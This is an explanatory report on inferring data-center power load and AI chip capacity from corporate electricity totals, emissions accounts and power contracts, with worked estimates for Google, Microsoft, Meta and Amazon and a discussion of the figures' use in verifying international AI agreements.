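# Power purchase agreements and corporate energy disclosures as evidence of data-center load

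## Data-center power and the records it leaves

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses and runs large computer systems. The biggest new ones hold AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a few of these can draw over 1,000 megawatts, enough to power a city the size of San Diego.

Data-center owners seldom publish how much power a given site uses. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) notes that large cloud companies treat that number as business-sensitive. Government surveys have not filled the gap in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, updated in May 2026, describes two attempts by the federal Energy Information Administration to collect such data. In a pilot study, the agency surveyed 50 data centers and received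 nine responses. In 2024 it tried to survey cryptocurrency mines, but a trade association and a mining company sued, and the agency agreed to stop and to destroy any data it had collected.

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips a company runs from records the company produces for other reasons: yearly electricity totals, emissions accounts, contracts with wind farms and reactors, and agreements with the local utility. Each step of the calculation adds error. Industry analysts already make such estimates, and a verifier, meaning the body or state that checks whether parties keep an international agreement on AI, might one day need them too.

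### Power, energy and overhead

A data center's load is the electric power it draws at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Energy is the total amount of electricity it uses over time. A site that draws 1 MW for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh in a year, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh). The Congressional Research Service uses the same calculation to equate 100 MW with the needs of roughly 80,000 American households, at 10,566 kilowatt-hours a year per home. Dividing a site's annual electricity use by 8,760 hours gives its average load. Both conversions matter here because companies report consumption in megawatt-hours and sign contracts in megawatts.

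IT power is the part of a data center's electricity that goes to servers, storage and networking. Most of the rest runs the cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total power to IT power, so a small server room that uses as much electricity for cooling and power supply as for its machines has a PUE of 2. Large sites have much lower PUEs. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group sizes data centers, cites an average of 1.09 across Google's fleet in 2025 and an industry average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. A 100 MW load therefore includes about 92 MW of IT power at Google's ratio and about 69 MW at the industry average.

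PUE also comes in two versions. Companies publish the average, which is a year's total energy divided by that year's IT energy. Estimating how much equipment a site can hold requires the peak version, total power capacity divided by IT capacity, which is slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few firms with the largest fleets, chiefly Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site.

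### A high and steady load

Even after subtracting overhead, capacity differs from use. Operators typically contract with utilities for the most power their facility could in theory demand, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). The computers rarely draw that much. Nvidia rates a server with eight of its H100 chips, a common AI chip of the past few years, at 10.2 kilowatts. Vercellino and colleagues cite tests in which such a server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts while training AI models, 18% below the rating. Epoch AI estimates that whole sites use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

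That is still high by the standards of most electricity customers. The usual measure is the load factor, average load divided by peak load. An ordinary business, which closes at night, has a load factor of around 0.5, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a study of how to find hidden AI chips from electricity data. A training run, in which chips process data to build a model, continues overnight and can hold the chips near their maximum power for long periods.

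The most useful public evidence on a working fleet comes from *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026), which uses 185 days of scheduling records to estimate the power used by 155,410 chips at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba. The fleet averaged about 56 MW, with a load factor of 0.82, and its load varied by only about 6% within a typical day. Load also grew by 39% between the first week and the last, which pulls the average below the final peak, so on any given day the fleet was probably steadier than 0.82 suggests. The weakness of this evidence is the lack of meter readings. Li modeled the power from how busy the chips were, and gives a range of 46 to 69 MW for the average.

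Other writers call AI load volatile because it swings over seconds and minutes. These swings matter a great deal to grid engineers but disappear in a yearly total. Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026), in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, describe swings of megawatts within a second, for instance when a training run pauses to save its progress and then resumes. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and grids together, contrasts the synchronized swings of training with the smooth daily rhythm of older data centers.

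Inference, which means running finished models for users, is a harder case because demand rises and falls with users' waking hours. But power use varies less than the number of requests, because a chip serving a model draws substantial power even when it is only lightly used. Li's fleet ran a good deal of inference, and its power use varied little over the day.

Because a data center's load is steady, its yearly energy total helps show how large the site is. If a data center averages 80 MW and has a load factor of 0.8, its peak is 100 MW. With an office building's load factor, the same average would imply a peak of 160 MW.

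### The records

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy the output of a particular power plant, or to settle its price in cash. An energy certificate is a tradable record that a given source generated one megawatt-hour, and its holder can sell it separately from the electricity. Emissions accounts divide a company's greenhouse gas emissions into scope 1 (from fuel it burns itself), scope 2 (from the electricity, heat and cooling it buys) and scope 3 (from its suppliers and from customers' use of its products). The utility contract in the table is usually an electric service agreement, in which a utility agrees to supply a large customer at a site on stated terms.

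| Record | Who writes it | For whom | How often | Past use, present capacity or future plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sustainability report | The company | Investors, customers, the public | Yearly, some months after the year ends | Past use, usually as one total for the whole company |
| Emissions inventory | The company, often with an outside firm checking it | The same readers, and regulators where the law requires it | Yearly | Past use, expressed as tonnes of carbon dioxide |
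| Power purchase agreement | The buyer and the plant's owner | Each other and the plant's lenders; the public mostly gets an announcement | Once per deal, for a term of many years | Mostly future plans |
| Utility contract | The utility and the company | Each other, and often a state regulator | Once per site, with later amendments | Present capacity and future plans |
| Securities filing | The company, under legal liability | Investors and the securities regulator | Quarterly and yearly, and after major events | All three: past spending, present property and leases, future commitments |

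The last column causes the most trouble. Suppose a company signs with a utility for 1,000 MW at a new campus. The buildings finished so far can take 400 MW, and the site averaged 150 MW over the past year. All three figures are true, and a news story might use any of them as "the size" of the data center. Adding the 150 MW in last year's electricity total to the 1,000 MW in the contract counts the same load twice.

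Annual figures for past power use soon understate the load of a fast-growing company. Alibaba's fleet, for example, grew by nearly two fifths in half a year. Plans overstate load when construction is delayed. Epoch AI, which was following Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, noticed that the company paused construction on the second phase in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with satellite images and found enough mismatches to warn against relying on company publications, permits or official timelines alone.

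The records also cover different things. A sustainability total covers a company, a PPA covers a power plant, and only the utility contract covers a particular data center. The plant in a PPA may be far from the data center. Huang and colleagues describe virtual agreements as the main form among the large technology firms. In these agreements, the buyer uses a distant plant for financial settlement and carbon accounting and takes no physical delivery. So a gigawatt of contracts in a sustainability report is not evidence of a gigawatt of data centers near the contracted plants or in any other particular place.

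### Power as a proxy for computing

Electricity use matters as evidence because every operation on a chip uses energy, and a data center cannot keep 100,000 chips busy on the power that 10,000 need. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) proposed energy monitoring for this reason in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100 chips. This follows from Nvidia's rating of 10.2 kW per eight-chip server, at which 12,500 servers draw 127.5 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the leading AI data centers were this size in mid-2024.

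The 130 MW figure covers only the servers. The chips, at 700 watts each, would account for 70 MW, and the processors, memory, fans and power conversion inside the servers account for the rest. The figure excludes building cooling and the network switches and storage outside the servers. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) includes the switches and storage and estimates about 150 MW of IT power. The 130 MW figure also assumes that every server runs at its full rating. Parshall estimates that servers draw about 80% of their rating in practice, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, which would reduce their total to about 100 MW.

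So 130 MW is more than the servers really use and less than a whole site must be able to supply, but the two errors happen to offset each other. If the working servers draw 100 MW, networking and storage add a tenth, and cooling adds a fifth to that subtotal, the site draws 132 MW. The 130 MW figure is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of the everyday draw of an efficient site with 100,000 H100s, even though its derivation is flawed.

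Any conversion from power to computing capacity goes out of date as newer chips do more work per watt, and a power figure without the type of chip is consistent with a wide range of capacities. Analysts therefore count in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100 by its rated speed on 8-bit numbers, a format common in AI training. On Epoch AI's list of the largest sites, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, and holds about 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 MW, but more computing capacity, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

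A company's yearly electricity total also includes data-center work other than AI, such as storing photographs, processing payments and hosting websites. Huang and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that servers with AI-type accelerator chips used only about 15% of the world's data-center electricity in 2024. The share must be far higher at a purpose-built AI campus, but for a company's whole fleet it is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation. The electricity total is strongest as evidence of an upper limit, because the company cannot have been running more chips than its power could supply.

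### The verifier's two questions

Suppose countries have agreed to limit AI development and each must declare its large data centers. A verifier needs to know whether each declared fleet is as large as its owner says, and whether any operator has left out a facility it was required to report. In Parshall's terms, both are questions of completeness, which is whether every relevant chip is accounted for, as distinct from correctness, which is whether the known chips do only what their owner declared. Yearly electricity figures are nearly useless for checking correctness, because a megawatt-hour used for forbidden training is the same as any other.

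When a company has declared its fleet, a verifier can compare the power the declared chips should draw with the power the site actually draws, a method Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. A higher draw than expected suggests undeclared chips, and a lower one is also worth questioning because some declared chips may be idle or somewhere else. They add that the comparison gets difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI machines with ordinary ones, and most large companies' fleets do both.

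For an undeclared facility, there may be no second figure to compare. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat detecting hidden capacity as a separate problem from monitoring known sites, and expect it to become unmanageable first as the facilities that matter get smaller. This difficulty appears early in company records. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW. That would add 0.2% to the annual total of a company that averages 3,000 MW, less than a warm summer might change it. If the operator doesn't publish totals, even that small increase would be missing from the public record.

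## Turning an annual electricity total into average load

Google and Microsoft each publish a yearly electricity total, which an outsider can turn into an estimate of data-center load in five steps.

1. Find the electricity total in the company's own data tables.
2. Check which sites and which twelve months it covers.
3. Divide it by 8,760 hours (8,784 in a leap year) to get the average load.
4. Correct for growth, because an expanding company ends the year above its average.
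5. Subtract offices, then cooling and other overhead, to reach IT power.

Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) reports that the company used 37,026,353 MWh of electricity in its 2025 fiscal year, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025. That is an average load of 4,227 MW. The same table lists total energy use, including diesel, natural gas and other fuels, as 37,461,476 MWh. Using that figure instead would overstate Microsoft's load by about 1%. If a company ran its data centers on its own gas turbines, however, the electricity row could miss much of the load.

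Google's data centers used 42 TWh of electricity in 2025, 38.4% more than in 2024, which is an average load of about 4.8 GW over the year. The electricity total and growth rate are from Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), as cited by the financial-data firm S&P Global in *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026).

The 42 TWh seems to be rounded down. TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* gives 30.8 TWh for 2024, and New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* gives an increase of 11.8 TWh, for a total of 42.6 TWh. The 0.6 TWh difference equals about 70 MW of average load, which would be a sizable data center but is small next to the other errors in this calculation.

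Secondhand accounts can also mix figures from different rows. New Project Media's full headline pairs 43.6 TWh, Google's company-wide total including offices, with a 39% increase that applies only to its data centers.

### Correcting for growth within the year

A growing company's yearly average describes it roughly as it stood in the middle of the year. To estimate the load at year-end, suppose that load starts the year at L and grows exponentially at a steady rate, so that it finishes at g times L. After a fraction t of the year, the load is L × g^t. Averaging this over the year (integrating from t = 0 to t = 1) gives:

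average load = L × (g − 1) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The year-end load is L × g. Dividing this by the average removes L, which outsiders don't know, and leaves:

year-end load = average load × g × ln(g) / (g − 1)

The published growth rate gives g, because under steady exponential growth each year's total is also g times the previous year's. For growth rates below about 40%, raising the average by half the yearly growth rate gives a result within 2% of the formula's.

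For Google, g is 1.384 and the correction is 1.171, so an average load of 4.8 GW over the year implies a load of about 5.6 GW at the end of December 2025. Microsoft's electricity use grew by 24.1%, so its correction is 1.112, and its load at the end of June 2025 was about 4.7 GW.

The assumption of steady growth suits Microsoft well, because its consumption rose by 24% to 33% in each of the five years after fiscal 2020. Google's growth, however, has been speeding up. In *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (2026), the climate and energy analyst Ketan Joshi counts a rise of 7 TWh in 2024 and 12 TWh in 2025. The growth between two annual totals mostly reflects the change from the middle of one year to the middle of the next, and the correction assumes that the same rate held for another six months. The result is not very sensitive to the growth rate. If Google's load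 grew at a rate of 50% throughout 2025, it ended the year at 5.8 GW, compared with 5.5 GW if it grew at 30%.

Large sites that open late in the year affect year-end load more than the annual average. ESG Dive reports that Amazon added over 1.2 GW of data-center capacity in the last quarter of 2025. If 1.2 GW came into service evenly over the quarter and ran at full power, it would raise year-end load by 1.2 GW but the annual average by only 0.15 GW. This difference cannot be calculated from annual totals.

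### Subtracting offices and overhead

Counting office electricity adds little error to the estimate. According to New Project Media, data centers account for over 97% of Google's electricity. Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) shows a 97% share for Meta in 2020 (6,966,000 of 7,170,000 MWh). Microsoft's fact sheet doesn't separate data centers from offices. If Microsoft resembles the other two, its data centers averaged about 4.1 GW in fiscal 2025. Doubling the share for offices and labs would lower that figure only to about 4.0 GW.

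Overhead matters more. Google's chief sustainability officer, Kate Brandt, confirms the company's average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09 in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026). Dividing Google's average load for 2025 by 1.09 gives about 4.4 GW of IT power. The year-end load of 5.6 GW becomes a little over 5.1 GW, if December's overhead matched the annual average.

Microsoft's fact sheet doesn't include a PUE, so an analyst has to use one from another source. Amazon's *2025 Year in Review* gives 1.14 for Amazon's own data centers and 1.25 as the average for public cloud companies. Dividing Microsoft's 4.1 GW by these two values gives a range of 3.3 to 3.6 GW of IT power. Brandt also cites a survey average of 1.54, but that covers many kinds of operators and is a poor guide to a company of Microsoft's size.

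### Which sites count

Microsoft and Google both set the boundary of their totals by operational control, so they count the sites they run, whether owned or leased. The data centers in Microsoft's new table of those it owns account for only 43% of its electricity, so leased data centers must account for most of the rest.

The same rule lets companies count rented buildings differently. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* for Alphabet, Google's parent company, says that Alphabet counts the electricity its own computers use at leased data centers. At colocation sites, where a landlord houses several tenants' machines, Alphabet puts the emissions from overhead electricity in scope 3, the category for suppliers and customers. Microsoft counts the emissions of buildings it rents in scopes 1 and 2, which suggests that it treats the overhead as its own. If each company rented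 a building with 10 MW of servers and 4 MW of cooling, Microsoft's total would include 14 MW and Google's 10 MW.

Google's total omits the colocation overhead, which falls in a scope 3 category that Ernst & Young lists at 555,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If Google calculated those emissions from local grid averages, and the sites' grids resemble those supplying the rest of the company, the missing electricity comes to about 1.6 TWh, or 0.2 GW of average load. Dividing all of Google's total by 1.09 causes a smaller error in the other direction, because it removes overhead that the total already leaves out at these sites.

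Leasing can also cause double counting, because a landlord's total can include electricity that its tenants also report. Joshi's *Data Collection* (2025), which compiles technology companies' energy and emissions figures, includes Equinix, a large data-center landlord. Adding Equinix's figure to Microsoft's could therefore count the same electricity twice.

Companies that report electricity by operational control count what is used by the machines they run. When an AI developer rents computing in a Microsoft data center, the electricity counts toward Microsoft's total, which doesn't show how much each customer used. A company's total is therefore evidence of the fleet it operates, but weak evidence of how much computing a particular AI developer has.

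### Which year, and which edition

Microsoft's fiscal year ends six months before Google's reporting year, so their annual totals cover different periods. Google's published total is 6.6 TWh higher, and Joshi wrote that Google's 2025 consumption put it far ahead of Microsoft. If Microsoft's electricity use kept growing at 24% a year, it used about 41.3 TWh in calendar 2025. Google's lead would then be only 2.3 TWh, and the difference in reporting periods would account for nearly two thirds of the published gap.

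Companies also revise old figures. Microsoft's policy is to recalculate past years after significant acquisitions, changes of method or corrections. Its latest fact sheet revises several years of water data because Microsoft found volumes it had not previously reported. Its past electricity figures look more stable. Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…*, a reading of the companies' 2025 reports, gives Microsoft's consumption as 10.8 million MWh in 2020 and 29.8 million in 2024, and the latest fact sheet gives the same figures when rounded to the same precision.

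Brandt gives the growth in Google's total electricity demand as 37%, but the 43.6 TWh for 2025 is only 36% more than the 32.1 TWh that TechRadar reported for 2024. Google may have revised the 2024 figure down slightly, or the 37% may measure something a little different. The discrepancy is too small to matter here, but a large acquisition could make it serious, because the acquired company's electricity use would look like growth. Taking both years from the same edition of a company's report avoids most of this problem.

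### What the accountants check

Both totals include estimates. Where Microsoft lacks primary electricity data, it estimates consumption from a site's capacity in megawatts or its floor space. Alphabet uses floor space and typical consumption for the type of building. Neither company discloses how much of its total is estimated. Inferring capacity from electricity is partly circular, because the analyst may be recovering a capacity figure that the company used in its estimate.

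Accounting firms review the results, but only for "limited assurance", the weaker of the two common levels. For Microsoft, Deloitte questioned staff and looked for numbers that seemed out of line. For a selection of figures, it also checked the arithmetic, compared them with underlying records or observed how Microsoft collected the data. Ernst & Young relied mainly on similar questions and analysis, and on learning how Alphabet's data systems work. Each firm concluded that it knew of no material changes the figures needed. An examination, the stronger kind of review, would have involved much more testing and led to an opinion that the figures were right.

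The reviews also leave out some numbers an analyst needs. Deloitte's review covers Microsoft's company-wide electricity for fiscal 2025 but excludes the breakdowns by region and site. It also excludes earlier years. Deloitte reviewed those years' figures at the time but gives no assurance on later revisions to them, which matters because the growth correction depends on the previous year's figure. Ernst & Young's schedule lists Alphabet's total energy, 44,046,500 MWh including fuels, but has no separate line for data-center electricity, which is used to calculate the 4.8 GW.

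A limited review offers reasonable protection against carelessly compiled figures. The accountants would probably not detect a data center that the company deliberately left out, because they work from the company's own records and its staff's answers.

### How old the number is

Google published its 2025 figures on June 30, 2026, six months after the year ended. Meta released its report for 2024 on September 12, 2025, more than eight months after that year ended. Microsoft was slower, with Deloitte's review of its report dated July 9, 2026, just over a year after the fiscal year ended. Microsoft's previous report came out in May 2025, according to Joshi's log, about 11 months after the year it covered.

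The average is older than these delays suggest because it represents the middle of the reporting year. Google's average was a year old when published, and Microsoft's was about 18 months old. Each remains the newest available for roughly another year.

For companies growing this fast, the reporting delay causes a larger error than offices or overhead do. If Microsoft kept growing at 24% a year, its load had reached about 5.9 GW by the time Deloitte signed the review, 39% above the average in the fact sheet. Google, at its 2025 growth rate, would have reached 6.6 GW by the day it published. Both figures are forecasts, and their errors grow with every month since the last reported year. They could be too high if construction was delayed, or too low if many new sites opened at once.

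### Who publishes a total

According to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026), no law requires companies to report many of these measures, and those they do report follow no common standard. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, ranked the four hyperscalers for Axios on transparency alone. Meta came first, Google and Microsoft roughly tied for second, and Amazon came last because it publishes the fewest measures. Amazon does not publish its electricity consumption, and Joshi notes that it stopped disclosing its data a few years ago.

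| Company | Electricity total | Average load | Separate figure for data centers? | Delay after year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 43.6 TWh in 2025, of which about 42 TWh in data centers | 4.8 GW (data centers) | Yes | 6 months |
| Microsoft | 37.0 TWh in the year to June 2025 | 4.2 GW (whole company) | Only for sites it owns | Just over 12 months |
| Meta | 18.4 TWh in 2024 | 2.1 GW (whole company) | Yes | Over 8 months |
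| Amazon | None | Unknown | No | 6 months, for its other figures |

The row for Meta covers an earlier year than the others. Axios reported in July 2026 that Meta's next report would probably appear in late summer or early fall. Meta's consumption grew by 20% in 2024, which puts its load at about 2.3 GW at the end of that year.

Amazon's lack of disclosure is the most serious gap among the four, since it probably has one of the largest data-center fleets. Boris Gamazaychikov, who co-founded a firm that advises companies on AI's environmental effects, told Axios that competition and being publicly traded make companies reluctant to share. Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, told Axios that every company building data centers should disclose its environmental footprint, and that Amazon would like a single standard.

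Amazon publishes two water figures that together give a rough estimate of its electricity use. Its data centers withdrew 2.48 billion gallons (9.4 billion liters) in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon's AI expansion drives emissions to record high* (2026), and Amazon's review of the year reports water use of 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 78 TWh, or an average load of 8.9 GW, nearly twice Google's.

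That estimate is much weaker than the others. Rounding the water ratio to 0.12 alone allows anything from 75 to 82 TWh. The two water figures may also cover different sites, and if the ratio counts only water that evaporates while the total counts all water withdrawn, 78 TWh is too high. But data-center operators usually calculate such ratios per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. If Amazon does the same, its 14% overhead would raise the total to about 89 TWh, or an average load of 10.2 GW. The calculation is good evidence that Amazon's data centers use more electricity than Google's, but it can't reliably show how much more.

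De Vries-Gao's ranking leaves out Apple, Oracle and the specialist AI developers. Axios cites a list by the financial firm Jefferies of the 15 companies with the most data-center power capacity, and the four hyperscalers hold about two thirds of the capacity on it. Even if Amazon resumed publishing its total, the four companies' totals would leave out the remaining third or so, except for any sites they lease from the other 11 companies.

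## Working back from emissions to electricity

Amazon does not publish its total electricity use, but it does publish the emissions from the electricity it buys. An outsider can work backward from those emissions to electricity, but only by knowing which of two accounting methods produced the emissions figure.

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private accounting standard with two methods for calculating scope 2 emissions. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses in each place by the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method takes account of the company's contracts, so electricity the company has matched with wind or solar purchases counts as zero emissions.

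Suppose a data center uses 100,000 MWh on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If its owner buys energy certificates for 90,000 MWh, its market-based emissions are 4,000 tonnes, although it draws exactly as much power as before. Only the location-based figure still depends on all the electricity used, so that is the one to invert:

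electricity = location-based emissions ÷ grid emissions per MWh

The divisor is called the emission factor. For a company with sites on many grids, it is the average of the grids' emission factors, weighted by the electricity the company uses on each.

### A test on Microsoft

Microsoft publishes both sides of the equation. Its location-based emissions for fiscal 2025 were Microsoft's reported 12,030,556 tonnes, and dividing these by its 37,026,353 MWh of electricity gives a factor of 0.325 tonnes per MWh. (The emissions also cover purchased steam and chilled water, but these make up less than 0.1% of the energy.)

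Dividing the emissions by 0.325 would necessarily return the right answer, so a real test needs a factor from another source. Microsoft's own factor for the previous year, 0.334, gives 36.0 TWh, which is only 2.6% too low. Its average for fiscal 2020, 0.402, would give 29.9 TWh for 2025, which is 19% too low. The average fell in every year between, because grids became cleaner, Microsoft expanded on cleaner grids, or both.

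The right factor is the one the company used, even if it is out of date. Microsoft multiplied its 2024–25 electricity use by 2023 grid data in the United States and by 2022 data in much of the rest of the world. Using more recent grid data would give a better estimate of the true emissions but a worse estimate of the electricity.

A wrong guess about location can cause a much larger error. Microsoft's factor works out at about 0.30 in North America, 0.57 in Asia and 0.25 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The table shows how much electricity an analyst would infer from Microsoft's worldwide emissions under different assumptions about where its data centers are.

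| Assumed location | Tonnes per MWh | Implied electricity | Implied average load | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in Asia | 0.57 | 21.1 TWh | 2.4 GW | −43% |
| All on the average US grid | 0.37 | 32.5 TWh | 3.7 GW | −12% |
| Microsoft's actual mix | 0.325 | 37.0 TWh | 4.2 GW | none |
| All in North America, at Microsoft's sites | 0.30 | 40.1 TWh | 4.6 GW | +8% |
| All in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 0.25 | 48.1 TWh | 5.5 GW | +30% |

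No analyst would assume that all of Microsoft's data centers are in Asia, and smaller mistakes about location cause smaller errors. If a company moved a tenth of its electricity use from North America to Asia and an analyst didn't notice, the analyst would overestimate the company's electricity use by about 8%.

Even within the United States, published emission factors differ. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) matched 403 large data centers to the grid areas that supply them and calculated an average factor of 0.545 tonnes per MWh, 48% above the national average of 0.37. Dividing Microsoft's North American emissions by that factor gives 11.5 TWh, but the company used about 21 TWh there.

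The 0.545 looks too high. Guidi and colleagues attribute 15% of the data centers' electricity to coal and 38% to natural gas. Coal plants emit roughly 1 tonne per MWh and gas plants about 0.4, so that mix should emit about 0.31 tonnes, close to Microsoft's 0.30. Their state figures, which range from 0.44 in Oregon to 1.035 in Wyoming, may be too high for the same reason. Still, a megawatt-hour can produce twice the emissions in one state as in another, and errors in the assumed rates are less likely to average out for a company with only a few sites.

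### Why market-based figures fail

Microsoft's market-based emissions for North America in fiscal 2025 were 1,232 tonnes. At 0.30 tonnes per MWh, that would imply an average load of half a megawatt for all of its data centers and offices on the continent, but the actual average was about 2.4 GW.

Market-based figures are also a poor guide to growth in electricity use. Microsoft's worldwide market-based total rose from 259,090 tonnes to 2,707,428 in one year, an increase that Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* puts at 945%, while its electricity use rose by 24%. Its location-based total rose by 21%, close to the growth in electricity use.

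Microsoft's market-based emissions rose mainly because it stopped using "spot" certificates to cover part of its electricity consumption. It had bought these separately from any electricity, under short-term contracts, from plants that already existed. It stopped buying them in February 2025 and left them out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year. In *Responsibly building the AI future*, Microsoft's president and chief sustainability officer explain that the company would rather spend the money on contracts that lead to new plants (Smith and Nakagawa, 2026). If Microsoft had kept matching the same share of its electricity, growth alone would have raised its market-based emissions to only about 322,000 tonnes.

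Microsoft also reports that it reached 100% renewable electricity in the same year, but this is a separate measure that gives credit for the renewable share of the ordinary grid supply. A company can therefore truthfully report both 100% renewable electricity and 2.7 million tonnes of market-based emissions, and readers cannot work out its load from either number.

Dividing the market-based figure by the electricity that Microsoft didn't match with renewable purchases gives an implausibly high emission rate. Microsoft reports 34.5 TWh of matched electricity, which leaves 2.5 TWh unmatched. 2.7 million tonnes over 2.5 TWh is 1.09 tonnes per MWh, more than a typical coal plant emits. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft bought more renewable electricity than it used in some markets. The surplus would raise the matched total without lowering emissions in other markets.

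### Amazon's electricity

The data table at the back of Amazon's sustainability report gives only market-based scope 2 emissions, which were 3.74 million tonnes in 2025. The location-based figure, 21.82 million tonnes, is in a footnote to Ernst & Young's review of Amazon's emissions. An analyst who worked back from the market-based figure would underestimate Amazon's electricity use by more than 80%.

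The calculation still needs Amazon's average emission factor. Microsoft's 0.325 is a reasonable first guess, because both companies run many data centers across several continents and both used a 2025 release of the US government's grid data. It gives 67 TWh a year, an average load of 7.7 GW.

Amazon's power contracts offer a weak check on this. Amazon says its cloud division tries to buy renewable electricity on the grids it draws from, and 62% of the company's contracted capacity is in the United States. Weighting Microsoft's regional factors by the location of Amazon's contracted capacity gives a factor of about 0.31 and an estimate of about 70 TWh. Using the US average factor of 0.37 lowers the estimate to 59 TWh, and using Microsoft's North American factor of 0.30 raises it to 73 TWh.

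That total covers warehouses, grocery stores, offices and electric delivery vans as well as data centers. The sustainability news site Trellis notes that Amazon does not break out emissions for its cloud business, so an analyst has to estimate the rest and subtract it:

- Vans: Amazon had 52,700 electric delivery vans at the end of 2025. If each drove 25,000 miles a year on half a kilowatt-hour per mile, together they used about 0.7 TWh.
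- Buildings: if warehouses, stores and offices cover between 500 million and a billion square feet and use 10 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year, they used 5 to 10 TWh.

Both are assumptions, but even generous ones leave most of the electricity to the data centers. Subtracting them from 67 TWh leaves about 56 to 61 TWh, or an average data-center load of 6.4 to 7.0 GW. Uncertainty about the emission factor widens that range to 5.5 to 7.6 GW. Google's data centers averaged 4.8 GW in the same year.

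This estimate is well below the one from Amazon's water use. In the summary for its cloud division, Amazon defines its water ratio as liters withdrawn per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, so the comparison should use the higher of the two earlier results, 89 TWh. If Amazon used that much in its data centers and another 8 TWh elsewhere, its average emission factor would have to be about 0.22, lower than Microsoft's average in any of its three main regions.

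The emissions estimate is more believable than the water estimate. Amazon's water total includes "shared" data centers, where it is one of several tenants, but its published ratio may not. If those sites use more water per kilowatt-hour than Amazon's own, dividing their water by Amazon's low ratio overstates their electricity use. Amazon's grids could also be somewhat cleaner than Microsoft's, which would make the emissions estimate too low and explain part of the gap.

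The growth in Amazon's electricity use is harder to estimate than the total. The company reports that emissions from purchased electricity rose 34% in 2025, and attributes the rise to data centers, electric vehicles and the electrification of buildings. This figure is market-based, so it is poor evidence that electricity use rose by 34%. The same measure fell by half between 2019 and 2023, from 5.50 to 2.76 million tonnes, while Amazon was expanding. To estimate the growth rate and convert the 2025 average load to a year-end load, an analyst would need the location-based figure for 2024, calculated by the same method.

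### Generators and construction

A company that generates its own electricity from gas, as xAI has done with turbines in Memphis, buys less from the grid, so its scope 2 emissions don't reflect that part of its load. The emissions from burning the gas count as scope 1 instead. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, so one that supplies a steady 100 MW emits about 350,000 tonnes a year.

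That is twice Microsoft's total scope 1 emissions of 170,887 tonnes, so a plant of this size would stand out in its accounts. Microsoft also lists its fuels separately. In fiscal 2025 it burned natural gas containing 73,445 MWh of energy, which would have produced an average of just over 3 MW of electricity even if all of it had gone into generators. This is strong evidence that Microsoft wasn't running large gas plants of its own before July 2025. Axios reports that Microsoft is now developing at least two data centers that will rely on gas, in Texas and West Virginia.

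Those plants' emissions may never appear in Microsoft's scope 1. If another company owns and runs a plant and sells Microsoft the electricity, the emissions belong in Microsoft's scope 2, even if the plant is next to the data center. Anyone estimating electricity use from the scope 2 total would then need to include the plant's own emission factor in the average.

Scope 1 is a far less sensitive test for Amazon. Amazon's 15.41 million tonnes come largely from burning fuel in trucks, aircraft and other machinery, and Ernst & Young's schedule combines emissions from vehicles, boilers and generators in one line. A 100 MW gas plant would add about 2%, roughly as much as the total grew in 2025. Only a plant of around a gigawatt, which would add 3.5 million tonnes, would be obvious.

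The Scope 3 category for capital goods, which covers emissions from making servers and other long-lived equipment, can hint at future load. Companies count these emissions when they buy the equipment, often before it draws any power. Microsoft's capital-goods emissions rose by 44% in fiscal 2025, to 9.0 million tonnes, much faster than its electricity use. Amazon's rose by 43% in 2025, to 17.0 million tonnes. These increases suggest that both companies were buying equipment faster than their current load was growing.

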